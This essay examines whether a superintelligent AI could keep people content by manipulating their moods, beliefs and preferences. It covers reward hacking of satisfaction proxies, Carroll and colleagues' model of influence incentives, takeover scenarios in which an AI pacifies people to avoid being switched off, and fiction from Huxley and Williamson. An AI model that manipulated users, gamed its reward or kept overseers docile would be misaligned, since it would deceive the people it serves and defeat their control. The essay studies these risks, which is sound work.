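# Could a superintelligent AI keep people content by managing their psychology, and why is that outcome treated as a warning sign?

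## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Managed contentment is contentment produced by influencing people's beliefs, moods or wants rather than improving their circumstances. Some writers on AI safety worry that a very capable AI tasked with keeping people satisfied would do it this way.

Suppose a country puts an AI in charge of its budget, schools and media. Each year a statistics office asks every adult how satisfied they are with their life, from 0 to 10, and the average answer is the AI's score. New clinics and housing would raise the score by a tenth of a point for every ten billion euros. Soothing messages, timed to each person's moods, would raise it by the same amount for one billion. A tenth of a point counts the same however it is gained, so an AI that does whatever raises the score most per euro will send the messages.

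The AI need not only send messages. The first billion spent on soothing people brings the easy gains, and at some point spending another billion that way does less than spending it on clinics. The AI then builds clinics. The likely result is a mixture of soothing and real improvements, and a citizen who pointed to the new clinic as proof of the AI's good work would be partly right.

Contentment here means a person's felt or reported satisfaction with their life, whatever caused it. The people in the example do feel better. They aren't lying on the form, and the AI hasn't forged their answers, so the case is harder to judge than ordinary fraud. A Controller here means an AI with enough power over institutions and information to shape the conditions in which a whole population lives and thinks. Discussions of the subject usually assume a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom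 defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. But a system that was merely good at predicting moods might be enough for the example, if it had enough of that power.

The worry combines three claims: that an AI could keep a population content by managing its psychology, that it would, and that this would be bad even though nearly everyone reports being happy. People accept some of these claims and reject others. A philosopher who thinks a life is good only to the extent that it feels good can accept the first two and welcome the outcome. An engineer may find the outcome both possible and dreadful, yet expect developers to catch an objective as crude as keeping people content long before any AI runs a country. A historian of propaganda might doubt that anyone could keep people content this way for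 long, since they get bored, talk to each other and notice that their practical problems remain.

Evidence for one claim rarely carries over to the others. If a chatbot lifts people's mood for a week in an experiment, that bears only on whether an AI could do so for a week. The claim that an AI would try to manage a population's psychology also doesn't strictly require that it could succeed. A Controller might try and fail, and the attempt might still do a lot of damage.

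### Three ways to move the answers

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons or evidence to weigh. Suppose the Controller runs a companion app whose records show that Maria rates her life more highly after praise, so the app praises her on the morning of the survey. Putting a sedative in the water supply would also be manipulation, because it doesn't involve her judgement at all.

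Selective information can shape what people believe even when every item is true. The Controller's news service reports at length on cities where rents have doubled and never mentions the neighbouring country where they fell. Readers conclude from these true reports that they are lucky with their own rents.

An engineered preference is a want that another agent deliberately caused a person to have. If most jobs are in warehouses, the Controller can have schools teach children to love warehouse routine and find travel unpleasant, so as adults they get what they want.

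The three differ in how easily their effects can be reversed. The effect of praise wears off, and someone who is missing a fact can learn it at any time and change their mind. A want is harder to change because it may not rest on a false belief that could be corrected. The warehouse worker who learns how the school formed her tastes may still have them. None of the definitions settles whether anyone has done wrong, because they also cover friends who cheer each other up, editors who choose stories, and parents who spend years shaping what their children want. Anyone who objects to the Controller has to explain how its case differs from these.

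### Where the score comes from

A reward function is the rule that scores what an AI does, and training pushes the AI to maximise that score. In the example, the rule is "take the average survey answer". Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that uses such a rule. The AI tries an action, the rule scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the AI to make high-scoring actions more likely, repeating this many times. Usually the AI is trained to maximise its total reward over a long run of actions, so it can learn to take a step that loses points now but earns more later. This matters for a Controller because reshaping what a generation wants is slow.

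For most of what people want from a chatbot, nobody can write the rule down. Developers therefore train on human feedback. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many thousands of picks the developers train a second model, a reward model, which gives any answer a number. A standard formula ties the numbers to the picks. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

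1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores predict that each answer wins half the time. A one-point lead for A predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and a three-point lead about 95%. The chatbot is then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward. That score predicts which answer a person will pick. A rater may pick an answer because it is right or because it is pleasant to read, and the formula treats both picks the same.

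An AI trained on a reward may end up pursuing something else that happened to go along with high scores, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. So even if a reward function favours managing people, it takes a separate argument to show that an AI trained on it would do so.

The survey average is also a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers care about. The designers care how well people's lives go, which no instrument can measure directly. The survey is a reasonable substitute while nobody is optimising the average, because we would expect people in pain or in damp flats to give lower answers, and a government could learn something from the pattern.

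Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once it is optimised. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s. For example, a call-centre manager might notice that the best staff finish calls quickly, and start paying bonuses for short calls. Staff then begin to hang up on customers with difficult problems. Average call length falls, but the manager can no longer use it to judge who is good at the job.

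In the Controller's case, the measure is people's own satisfaction, so tampering with it also affects the people who would notice that something was wrong. By contrast, if someone holds a match under a thermostat in a cold house, the heating goes off, but anyone inside can still tell that it is cold. Bostrom's examples of machines that are told to make people happy and follow the instruction to the letter have the same feature as the Controller's case.

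### What the score should track

To say that the survey no longer measures well-being, one needs some idea of what well-being is. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. By that standard the soothing messages improved people's lives, provided that the mood behind the answers was real. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant illusions, is the best-known challenge to this view.)

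According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. In most versions, what the person wants must actually happen, not just seem to. If Maria wants friends who admire her, an app that imitates them leaves her want unmet, however she feels. The warehouse worker is a harder case because she wants the routine and has it, so the simplest version of the theory gives no grounds for objecting to her situation.

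Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. They can therefore object that a contented population that knows little is missing something. But they would have much less to object to, at least on grounds of well-being, if the Controller gave people a passion for mathematics and long friendships and they then had plenty of both.

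Telling an AI to give people what they want leaves a philosophical question open, because "what they want" has several meanings. Suppose a man says he wants to stop gambling but buys a scratch card every Friday. His stated preference, what he says he wants or approves of, is to stop. His revealed preference, what an observer would infer from his choices, is to buy the card. His informed preference is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts, such as the odds and how much he has spent on cards over ten years, and had thought them through. It might match either of the other two, or neither.

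A life-satisfaction survey comes closest to measuring stated preferences, which a Controller can shift with a well-timed compliment. The Controller can shift revealed preferences by choosing which options people have. Informed preferences can also be engineered, although withholding a fact doesn't change what someone would want if they knew it. Even if the warehouse worker knew every fact, including the facts about her schooling, she might still want what the school taught her to want.

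### Huxley's Controllers and Williamson's humanoids

Novelists had explored much of this before AI research existed as a field. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) gives an especially clear example of engineered preference. Its World State grows people in bottles and fits each caste, from Alpha down to Epsilon, to its work. In the opening chapter, a hatchery moves embryos bound for mines and steelworks in the tropics through alternating hot and cool tunnels. It exposes them to hard X-rays in the cool ones, so they leave the bottle with a horror of cold. It half-starves future rocket-plane engineers when they are upright and doubles their nourishment when they are upside down, so they are truly happy only when standing on their heads. The hatchery's director explains that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

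Huxley's World Controllers are human officials, not machines. In the novel's sixteenth chapter, one of them, Mustapha Mond, defends the system to an outsider but concedes that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that the audience can feel. The state still bans Shakespeare, because beautiful old things might draw people away from the new ones, and it restricts science for similar reasons. Mond says of the citizens that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get", which is close to a definition of success under a simple desire-satisfaction theory.

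Mond also cites two experiments. When the Controllers put all of Ireland on a four-hour working day, the result was unrest and a large rise in the use of soma, the state's tranquillising drug. When they settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas and let them run it, civil war broke out within six years and killed 19,000. Huxley made up these results, so they are not evidence about people, but they help explain Mond's reasoning. The Irish gained nothing from shorter hours because the state had already conditioned them for longer ones. Once a state has conditioned people for one kind of life, a better kind may not make them happier, and a ruler who considers only happiness will see no reason to offer it.

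Soma changes people's moods but not their circumstances. When Bernard Marx learns in the same chapter that Mond is exiling him to an island, he sobs and begs, and Mond has him dosed with soma vapour and put to bed, but the exile stands. The islands also help keep the population content, because they take in everyone too independent-minded to fit, and removing discontented people raises the average contentment of those who remain. The novelist Robert Silverberg, in *Drug Themes in Science Fiction* (1974), a survey for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, read soma as "an instrument of repression". But he also pointed out that thirty years later, in *Island*, Huxley built an ideal society around another drug, moksha, which its users call a revealer of reality. If Silverberg is right about the two drugs, the later Huxley objected to soma because it dulled the mind, not because it made people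 happy chemically.

Mond knowingly chose contentment, but nobody in Jack Williamson's Humanoids stories does. An inventor grieving over a war that his discovery made possible builds robots under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". In the first story, "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), the robots take over every activity that might injure someone and operate on the brains of people who resist. The inventor himself comes back from surgery with no memory of his past life and says he is happy.

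The drug euphoride appears in the sequel, *The Humanoids*, serialized in 1948 and published as a book in 1949. A physicist's wife complains that she is bored because the robots forbid anything with a trace of risk. They give her euphoride, which empties her mind and leaves her cheerful. The Prime Directive doesn't mention happiness. Relaxing the ban would have cured her boredom but exposed her to harm, and the drug ended her complaint with the ban still in place. Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, reportedly told Williamson that the novel was the best nontechnical account yet of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate.

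At the end of the book the robots alter the physicist's mind too, and he wakes up no longer seeing any reason to oppose them. Williamson said in a 1991 interview that he had meant the ending as a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He said he had seen reviews from about fifty newspapers, and that no two reviewers had read the ending the same way.

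## The view that managed contentment is a failed objective

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, think of managed contentment as an accident that could happen without anyone wanting Huxley's World State. A developer gives an AI a goal that sounds kind, and the most effective way to achieve exactly that goal turns out to be changing people.

### From smiles to happiness

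In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote a human value and chooses happiness. He thinks she would have similar trouble with justice, freedom or democracy. Her AI maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so she needs one that gives the highest numbers to the outcomes she would call happy.

A designer could start by telling the AI to make us smile, which a camera can check. In Bostrom's example, the AI paralyses our facial muscles so that we smile all the time. Improving people's lives would also make them smile, but it would take longer, and they would still stop smiling on the day their dog died, whereas paralysis would keep everyone smiling every day.

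The philosopher John Danaher, who went through Bostrom's sequence for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, raised the natural objection that programmers could rule out the paralysis in advance, since Bostrom had already thought of it. Suppose the programmer does forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. She then asks it to make us happy instead, and it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. With good enough technology, it might even copy our minds into computers and give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug.

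Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a chapter summary from an online reading group on his book, explains that the AI does what you ask, but the easiest way to satisfy the request turns out to be unforeseen and destructive.

A smile can be seen as the end of a chain. Something good happens to a person, they realize it, their mood lifts, their brain sends a signal and their face moves. An AI whose goal is to produce smiles can intervene at any link, and the later links take less work. Each of the programmer's repairs moves the goal to an earlier link, and the AI intervenes there instead. If the programmer next moved the goal from pleasure to people's belief that their lives are going well, the AI could change what they believe. If the goal became people getting what they want, the AI could change what they want.

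Bans have a similar weakness. For the AI that runs a country, soothing messages did for one billion euros what clinics did for ten. If the government bans the messages, the AI could switch to slanted news for two billion, and if the government bans that too, to school lessons for four. Clinics become its best option only after the government has thought of and banned every cheaper method, and a superintelligence would presumably know of more methods than the government does.

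Marvin Minsky, who admired Williamson's novel, warned in 1984 that the wider the range of methods we leave to a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes this warning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, describes a similar retreat in *Happiness maximizer*. The argument begins with an AI that values smiling faces, then moves to pleasure, happiness, "true happiness", and finally an AI that does what we mean. Bill Hibbard had proposed training AIs to value smiling faces, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it. It sounds reasonable at first to say that we should *just* make the AI value smiles, but "just" no longer fits by the end, because defining true happiness would require settling a good part of moral philosophy.

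Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence might know what the programmer meant, but its goal is to make people happy, and her intentions would matter to it only where they help with that. He describes an AI whose goal is to please the project's sponsor. While the AI is weak, it can do so only by being useful and agreeable, so it behaves as the sponsor hoped. Once it can implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, it does that instead. The years of good behaviour were poor evidence of what the AI would do later, because the same goal produced both.

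These are thought experiments about an AI with a single written goal and vast power, and nobody trains today's chatbots that way. Some early writing also assumed too much. Muehlhauser and Helm compared a superintelligent AI to a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise rules and lacks common sense, whereas current language models handle vague requests well. This doesn't undermine Bostrom's argument, because his AI can understand the request as well as anyone, but the argument still depends on the AI pursuing the goal as written.

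### Making people easier to satisfy

Bostrom's programmer picked a poor target, but the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), described a problem that a more careful developer would also face. Suppose she scores the AI on how well it satisfies people's preferences, whatever they turn out to be, instead of telling it what is good for them. The AI can then raise its score by changing the world to fit those preferences or, if it can influence what people will want later, by making their preferences easier to satisfy.

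Russell's best-known example is the social media feed. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they already like, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggested that people with extreme views are more predictable. His account of what such algorithms learn remains an unsettled hypothesis. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that many empirical questions remain about whether real recommender systems discover harmful ways to influence users over the long term.

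Their own opening example is closer to managed contentment. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse future requests for junk food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her health worries works better than nagging her about vegetables. So it soothes her, and supports her when she goes back to eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though she would have found this outcome horrifying when she made her original request.

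Muehlhauser and Helm offered two reasons why it would be easier to change what people want than to give it to them. First, people's preferences are often inconsistent. If someone prefers the coast to the city, the city to the mountains and the mountains to the coast, no home will suit them until their preferences change. Second, people want things that only one of them can have. If two brothers each want to inherit the whole farm, an AI can either satisfy one of them or change both so that they want something else.

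They argued that an AI that maximised the satisfaction of human desires would therefore probably do better by rewiring everyone to want nothing more than to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia around people's current desires. They specified that they meant real satisfaction, which desire-satisfaction theories usually require. That requirement doesn't rule out the rewiring, because people would actually be lying on the ground, as they wanted. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom they quote, had warned in 2010 against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

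### A model in which people change

Carroll and colleagues expressed Russell's argument mathematically. They began with the standard model behind reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (situations), a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward. The reward function never changes, so using it to represent what a person wants means assuming that the person always wants the same things.

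Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, drops that assumption. It adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers anything that affects how they would rate what the AI does: preferences, beliefs, emotions. Each action can now change the person as well as the world. In symbols, the rule

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

gives the chance of each next state s and each next state of mind θ, given the present ones and the AI's action a. Flattery, slanted news and engineered preferences all fit into this model, because each of them changes θ.

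The same action can now get a different score from the same person at different times, so the developer has to decide which version of the person does the scoring. The real-time objective uses the person as they are at each step. Over a run of H steps, the AI maximises the sum of

R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

from t = 0 to t = H − 1. It looks like the fair choice, since the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. An annual satisfaction survey works this way too, because every year the people who fill in the form are whoever they have become by then. So do recommender systems that use reinforcement learning, according to Carroll and colleagues, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. (The paper compares seven other objectives, which have problems of their own.)

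Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence against a baseline in which the AI does nothing. People would still change, as they age or read the news, so the model assigns a probability to each possible path of θ over time. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities from the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive in a given setting if *every* policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

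The definition is deliberately broad. It doesn't depend on intentions, so it also covers an AI that changes people as a side effect of something else. It includes good influence too, such as that of a tutor whose pupil comes to enjoy algebra. It can also be hard to apply. If an AI has run a country's schools for twenty years, nobody knows what the pupils would have wanted without it. Carroll and colleagues accept that this do-nothing baseline is difficult to establish in practice.

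### Bob and the conspiracy content

In one example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind. He rates being shown the content at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. In a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, doing nothing scores +10 in the natural state of mind and −100 in the influenced one.

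At the first step Bob isn't a conspiracy theorist yet, so the AI loses 100 points for showing him the content. At the second step he is one and gives the AI 100 points, which brings its total back to zero. An AI that did nothing would have 20 points by then, so influencing Bob still scores lower. At the third step Bob gives the AI another 100 points, which brings its total to 100, compared with 30 if it had done nothing.

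| Steps | Total if the AI always does nothing | Total if it always influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Mixing the two actions never scores higher than the better column, so for any run longer than two steps, the best policy under the real-time objective is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist immediately and keep him that way. If Bob could judge all ten steps as the person he was at the start, he would give that policy −1,000 and the do-nothing policy +100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give that policy +1,000 and the do-nothing policy −1,000.

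Someone who likes the real-time objective may accept the result because 800 is more than 100, so Bob is better off if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute even for one person at two different times. Letting the original Bob object more strongly the longer the run is might ensure that changing him never gives a higher total. But the conspiracist Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two versions would keep escalating without end.

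The second example is harder for critics of the AI. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but when she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her at those times too. The example uses the same numbers as Bob's, so the real-time objective favours nudging her. Yet many people would welcome the trainer and be appalled by Bob's feed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to identify the right behaviour. Their model can show when an AI gains by changing someone, but showing that the change is wrong takes a further argument.

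They also describe a case based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. The human player has favourite jobs, and comes to like whatever job they do more of. Every soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves delivering onions has three chances per soup to enjoy it. If the player starts out caring only about plates, a robot partner that maximises the real-time objective gains by blocking the way to the plates until the player gives up and fetches onions. Before long the player prefers onions. This is the warehouse school in miniature. The robot never lies to the player or flatters them. It only limits what they can do and lets habit do the rest. (Carroll and colleagues worked this out as a scenario, so it shows what the robot would gain, not what a trained robot has done.)

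### When changing people always pays

Bob's case depends on particular numbers. Theorem 1 in the same paper is more general but applies only to a simplified class of settings.

The person has two possible states of mind, natural (θ_N) and influenced (θ_I), and starts in the natural one. Actions have fixed effects, with no chance involved. The person changes only if the AI takes one particular action in one particular state, which it is able to reach, and after that the person can never change back. The setting is also finite. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns over an endless run, starting from state s and state of mind θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state just after the influencing action. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

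r̄(π, s*, θ_I) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_N) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person and ε is a positive number, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive for any sufficiently long run.

If an AI can, in the long run, satisfy the changed person better per step than it could ever satisfy the unchanged one, then over a long enough run every optimal policy changes the person. The loss from changing them occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step, so even a small gain per step eventually adds up to more than the loss.

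Suppose a Controller can achieve an average satisfaction of at most 7.0 with people as they are. Schools that teach children to love warehouse work would eventually raise it to 7.2, but would lower it to 6.5 during a twenty-year changeover. The changeover loses ten points in total (half a point a year for twenty years), and the extra 0.2 a year takes another fifty years to make up that loss. So an AI that adds up the annual scores over more than seventy years gets a higher total by reshaping the children, even though average satisfaction ends up only 0.2 points higher.

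The theorem's "sufficiently long" condition matters because the theorem counts a point in eighty years the same as a point today, whereas developers often train AIs to give later rewards less weight. If the Controller discounted the future by 5% a year, the permanent gain from the schools would be worth about 1.4 points today, less than the roughly 6.4 points lost in the changeover, so it would leave the schools alone. The theorem also assumes that the AI could satisfy people better once it had changed them. A theorem can't establish whether an AI could actually produce a more easily satisfied state of mind in a population, because that depends on facts about people. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the AI stops, but the calculations in his case don't depend on the theorem.

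The real-time objective would also leave some people alone. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate his life and rate it at −10 at every step, so the assistant does better by not motivating him. The objective favours changing people only when the changed person would give higher scores. It pushes them towards being easy to please, and never towards anything difficult that they would enjoy less.

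Changing how far ahead an AI plans can remove one kind of influence but make room for another, as with Bostrom's smiles. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no use for a change that takes fifty years to produce a benefit, but Carroll and colleagues point out that some influence works immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and leaves the reader disillusioned tomorrow, and an AI that plans one step ahead doesn't take that later effect into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. With a longer horizon, though, a recommender might discover how to make people addicted, which clickbait alone doesn't do.

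### Contentment as a means of control

In the cases so far, the AI wanted people to be satisfied because it was scored on their satisfaction. An AI that was indifferent to happiness might also want a contented population, because discontented people strike, sabotage things and try to switch machines off. An AI whose only goal was to make steel would have a reason to keep a town cheerful if that let it run the mill without interruption. Mustapha Mond, a ruler in Huxley's *Brave New World*, similarly keeps people content for the sake of stability.

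*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists social manipulation among the abilities that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. Such an AI could use it to escape human control and win support. Keeping a whole population content for generations would require considerably more.

*Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025), an essay signed A. Nobody, describes a fuller case, in which an AI keeps a small human population as emergency caretakers who could repair its systems after, for example, a severe solar flare. The AI could force them to work, but unhappy people might rebel. It could alter their brains or genes to make them obedient, but that might damage the ability to improvise that made them worth keeping. So it makes them comfortable and raises them to know no other life. After a few generations they can't imagine an alternative, and they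 look after the AI willingly because all their comforts depend on it.

The essay acknowledges weak points in its own argument. An AI of this kind wouldn't truly need humans, and even a small risk of rebellion might be enough for it to get rid of them. The essay also predicts trouble if the AI restricts childbearing, and says too much control could leave the caretakers useless in an emergency. People who are content and never question anything may be bad at tasks such as restarting a power station.

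The premise of indifference raises a further difficulty. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which discusses futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens, argues that their survival depends on the AIs caring about humanity at least a little. It compares this to how people would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we would probably not let die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. An AI with no such concern would have little reason to keep anyone alive, content or otherwise, once it could manage without them. So the stability argument seems most plausible for a period in which AIs have great power but still depend on people to mine ore, repair cables and run chip factories, because a quiet workforce would then be valuable. After that period, the AIs would no longer have this reason to keep people comfortable, and could stop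 doing so.

Even then, the steelmaking AI would only need people to be content enough not to interfere, so it could stop raising their contentment once the strikes ended. A satisfaction maximiser would continue for as long as it could raise the score. The steelmaking AI could also use other methods, such as surveillance or setting groups against each other, if they took fewer resources than keeping people happy. Nobody has shown that keeping people content would usually take the fewest.

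### Why a contented population could be a catastrophe

People who see managed contentment as a failed objective call it a catastrophe even if nobody objects, whatever the AI's reasons for producing it. They start from the claim that happiness isn't the only thing that matters.

Yudkowsky made that case in a 2007 essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Gregory Stock had suggested that pills would one day provide the joy of scientific discovery better than real discoveries do. Yudkowsky thought such pills were probably possible but didn't want to take one. He wanted to make real discoveries as well as enjoy making them, and a pill would give him only the enjoyment.

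Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile* explains why leaving out even one human value would be so dangerous. Suppose an AI shares almost all our values, but nobody has told it that people get bored. It might work out the single best experience there is and repeat it for ever. The resulting world would be nearly worthless, not just slightly worse, because the AI would have given up all variety to get a little more of everything else.

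The same reasoning applies to a satisfaction score. If true beliefs don't count towards it, the Controller can raise the score by hiding every fact that upsets people more than it helps them. It doesn't need to dislike the truth to do this, because it gives up anything that isn't scored whenever doing so raises the score even slightly.

Muehlhauser and Helm considered whether developers could avoid this by defining happiness precisely, using the neuroscience of their day. That research suggested that pleasure is a gloss that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. An AI that maximised pleasure in this sense could use drugs or surgery to put the maximum gloss on every sensation. It could also rebuild our brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, got all the gloss. Most people would hate either result, which Muehlhauser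 and Helm take as a sign that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

People do recoil from the bodies on the ground, but that reaction is weaker evidence against a milder case. They may recoil because the bodies are helpless, or because nothing will ever happen to them again, and not because pleasure matters less than we thought. A country in which people work, marry, go to concerts and receive soothing messages has neither feature. Muehlhauser and Helm's example shows that a world with as much pleasure as possible can still be terrible, but not how much is wrong with a world that is merely happier than it would be if people knew more.

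Anyone who calls the outcome a catastrophe must also think it would last. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, but also if humanity survived in a civilisation that had gone permanently wrong, which he called an unrecoverable dystopia. He sorted these dystopias by who wants them. In some, nobody likes the situation but no one can change it, and in others a small group forces its wishes on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have but are mistaken about how good it is. His examples include a world that never recognises some serious injustice, and one in which people replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines feel nothing.

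Managed contentment fits this description well, and Bob's example suggests why it might persist. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI to keep showing him conspiracy content, even if he stops being one. An AI that maximises the real-time objective won't change him back, because that would lower its score. Discontent builds up in an ordinary dictatorship, and the rulers have to spend money on police, whereas hardly anyone in a contented population would want to vote the Controller out. Visitors who asked the inhabitants would hear only praise, a danger Stuart Armstrong had in mind when he wrote about "siren worlds".

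Bostrom had warned of something similar in an early paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a badly designed superintelligence might create a world that we would now judge desirable but that would turn out to be a false utopia, in which things essential to human flourishing had been irreversibly lost.

Ord didn't think that every long dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe. If a bad regime ends and leaves people's chances of a good future much as they were, he would call it a dark age. If a Controller kept a country soothed for thirty years and then broke down, people would have lost thirty years, provided the libraries were still there and people could again learn what had happened and argue about it. But if it had spent three hundred years raising children who had no wish to know, people might not recover even after it broke down. Even then, Ord's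 verdict depends on the claim that the contented people were missing something worth having, which a hedonist would deny.

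## The view that contentment is what counts

Hedonists would deny it because they think nothing can be missing from a person's life, so far as that person's own good goes, unless it makes a difference to how the life feels. Applied to the Controller, their argument has four steps:

1. Only pleasure and suffering make a life better or worse for the person living it.
2. A pleasure can feel the same whatever caused it.
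3. So the cause of a pleasure matters to how well the life goes only through its effects on other pleasure and suffering.
4. Managed contentment is therefore as good for people as equally pleasant contentment from any other source, unless it costs them pleasure later.

Hedonists can still care a great deal about clinics. As Buscicchi explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, they accept that events in the world, such as winning a Nobel Prize, improve people's lives, but only because those events lead to something like pleasure. A clinic can prevent years of pain, whereas a soothing message may wear off within hours. A hedonist would count that against the messages, along with the risk that a woman who feels soothed may not get a lump checked.

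Where those drawbacks are small, though, hedonism favours the messages, because they are much cheaper. A government that insisted on clinics would leave its citizens feeling worse for the sake of something they would never feel. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote that "prejudice apart" the game of push-pin was worth as much as music and poetry, and more if it gave more pleasure. Huxley's Mond admits that *Othello* is better than the feelies, but Bentham would have disagreed if audiences enjoyed the feelies more.

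A hedonist can still disapprove of the Controller. Hedonism is a claim only about well-being, so a hedonist can think it's wrong to lie to people even when the lie doesn't harm them. But they can't say that the citizens' lives are going badly. Utilitarian hedonists, who judge actions by the total balance of pleasure over suffering, can't call the lying wrong unless it lowers that total.

### Skinner on planned and unplanned shaping

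The psychologist B. F. Skinner defended planned communities without relying on hedonism. He spent his career studying reinforcement, in which behaviour becomes more frequent because something rewarding follows it. His novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a rural community of about a thousand people, whose founder, Frazier, shows a group of visitors round. Members work about four hours a day, and unpleasant jobs earn more credit per hour. The community raises its children in nurseries and gradually trains them in self-control. At three or four, children get a lollipop coated in powdered sugar, so that any lick will show, and they may eat it later in the day if they haven't licked it.

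Frazier says that members nearly always do what they want, and that the community makes sure they want what is best for themselves and for everyone else. He tells the visitors, "Their behavior is determined, yet they're free."

Skinner made this argument without a story in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). Parents, employers, advertisers and accident shape what people do and want, even when nobody plans it. If a government declines to plan, these other influences still control people. The choice is therefore between planned and unplanned shaping, and Skinner saw no reason to expect better results from the unplanned kind. If the Controller hadn't taught the warehouse worker to love routine, she would have picked up her tastes from her parents, friends and television. Someone who objects that a school caused her wants has to explain why those other causes would have been better.

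This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people's wants are their own until an AI interferes, but it doesn't show that all shaping is equally acceptable. A maths teacher and a confidence trickster both change what people do, and Skinner agreed that some kinds of control are much worse than others. He even worried about a version of managed contentment. People fight back against threats and punishments but rarely revolt against rewards, so he thought the real threat was a system of slavery designed so well that the slaves never rebelled.

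Skinner's safeguard was that whoever designs a culture should also have to live in it. Walden Two's Planners do, and they serve for a limited term. An AI Controller wouldn't live as the warehouse workers do, so it would fail this test however happy they were. Skinner also judged a culture mainly by whether it would survive, and he treated feelings as by-products of behaviour. His argument weakens one objection to the Controller, but he didn't believe contentment was enough.

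### Pearce on engineering mood

The British philosopher David Pearce wants people to feel as good as possible and would change their biology to achieve this. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) predicts that people will edit their own genes to raise their hedonic set-point, the level of mood a person tends to return to after good or bad events. He looks forward to "gradients of lifelong bliss", in which moods would still rise and fall but within a pleasant range. He thinks gene editing could eventually make unpleasant experience physically impossible.

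Nobody has to believe anything false for this to work. A woman with a raised set-point could read that rents had doubled and know exactly how her city compared with others. The gradients matter because if bad news didn't lower her mood at all, she might see less reason to do anything about the rents.

The people in Pearce's essay choose their own changes. He compares them to computer users who prefer open-source software because they don't want a large corporation controlling their machines, and he says you don't want governments controlling your state of mind through drug laws. He doesn't discuss an AI that imposes a better mood on everyone, but he would presumably object to it for the same reason.

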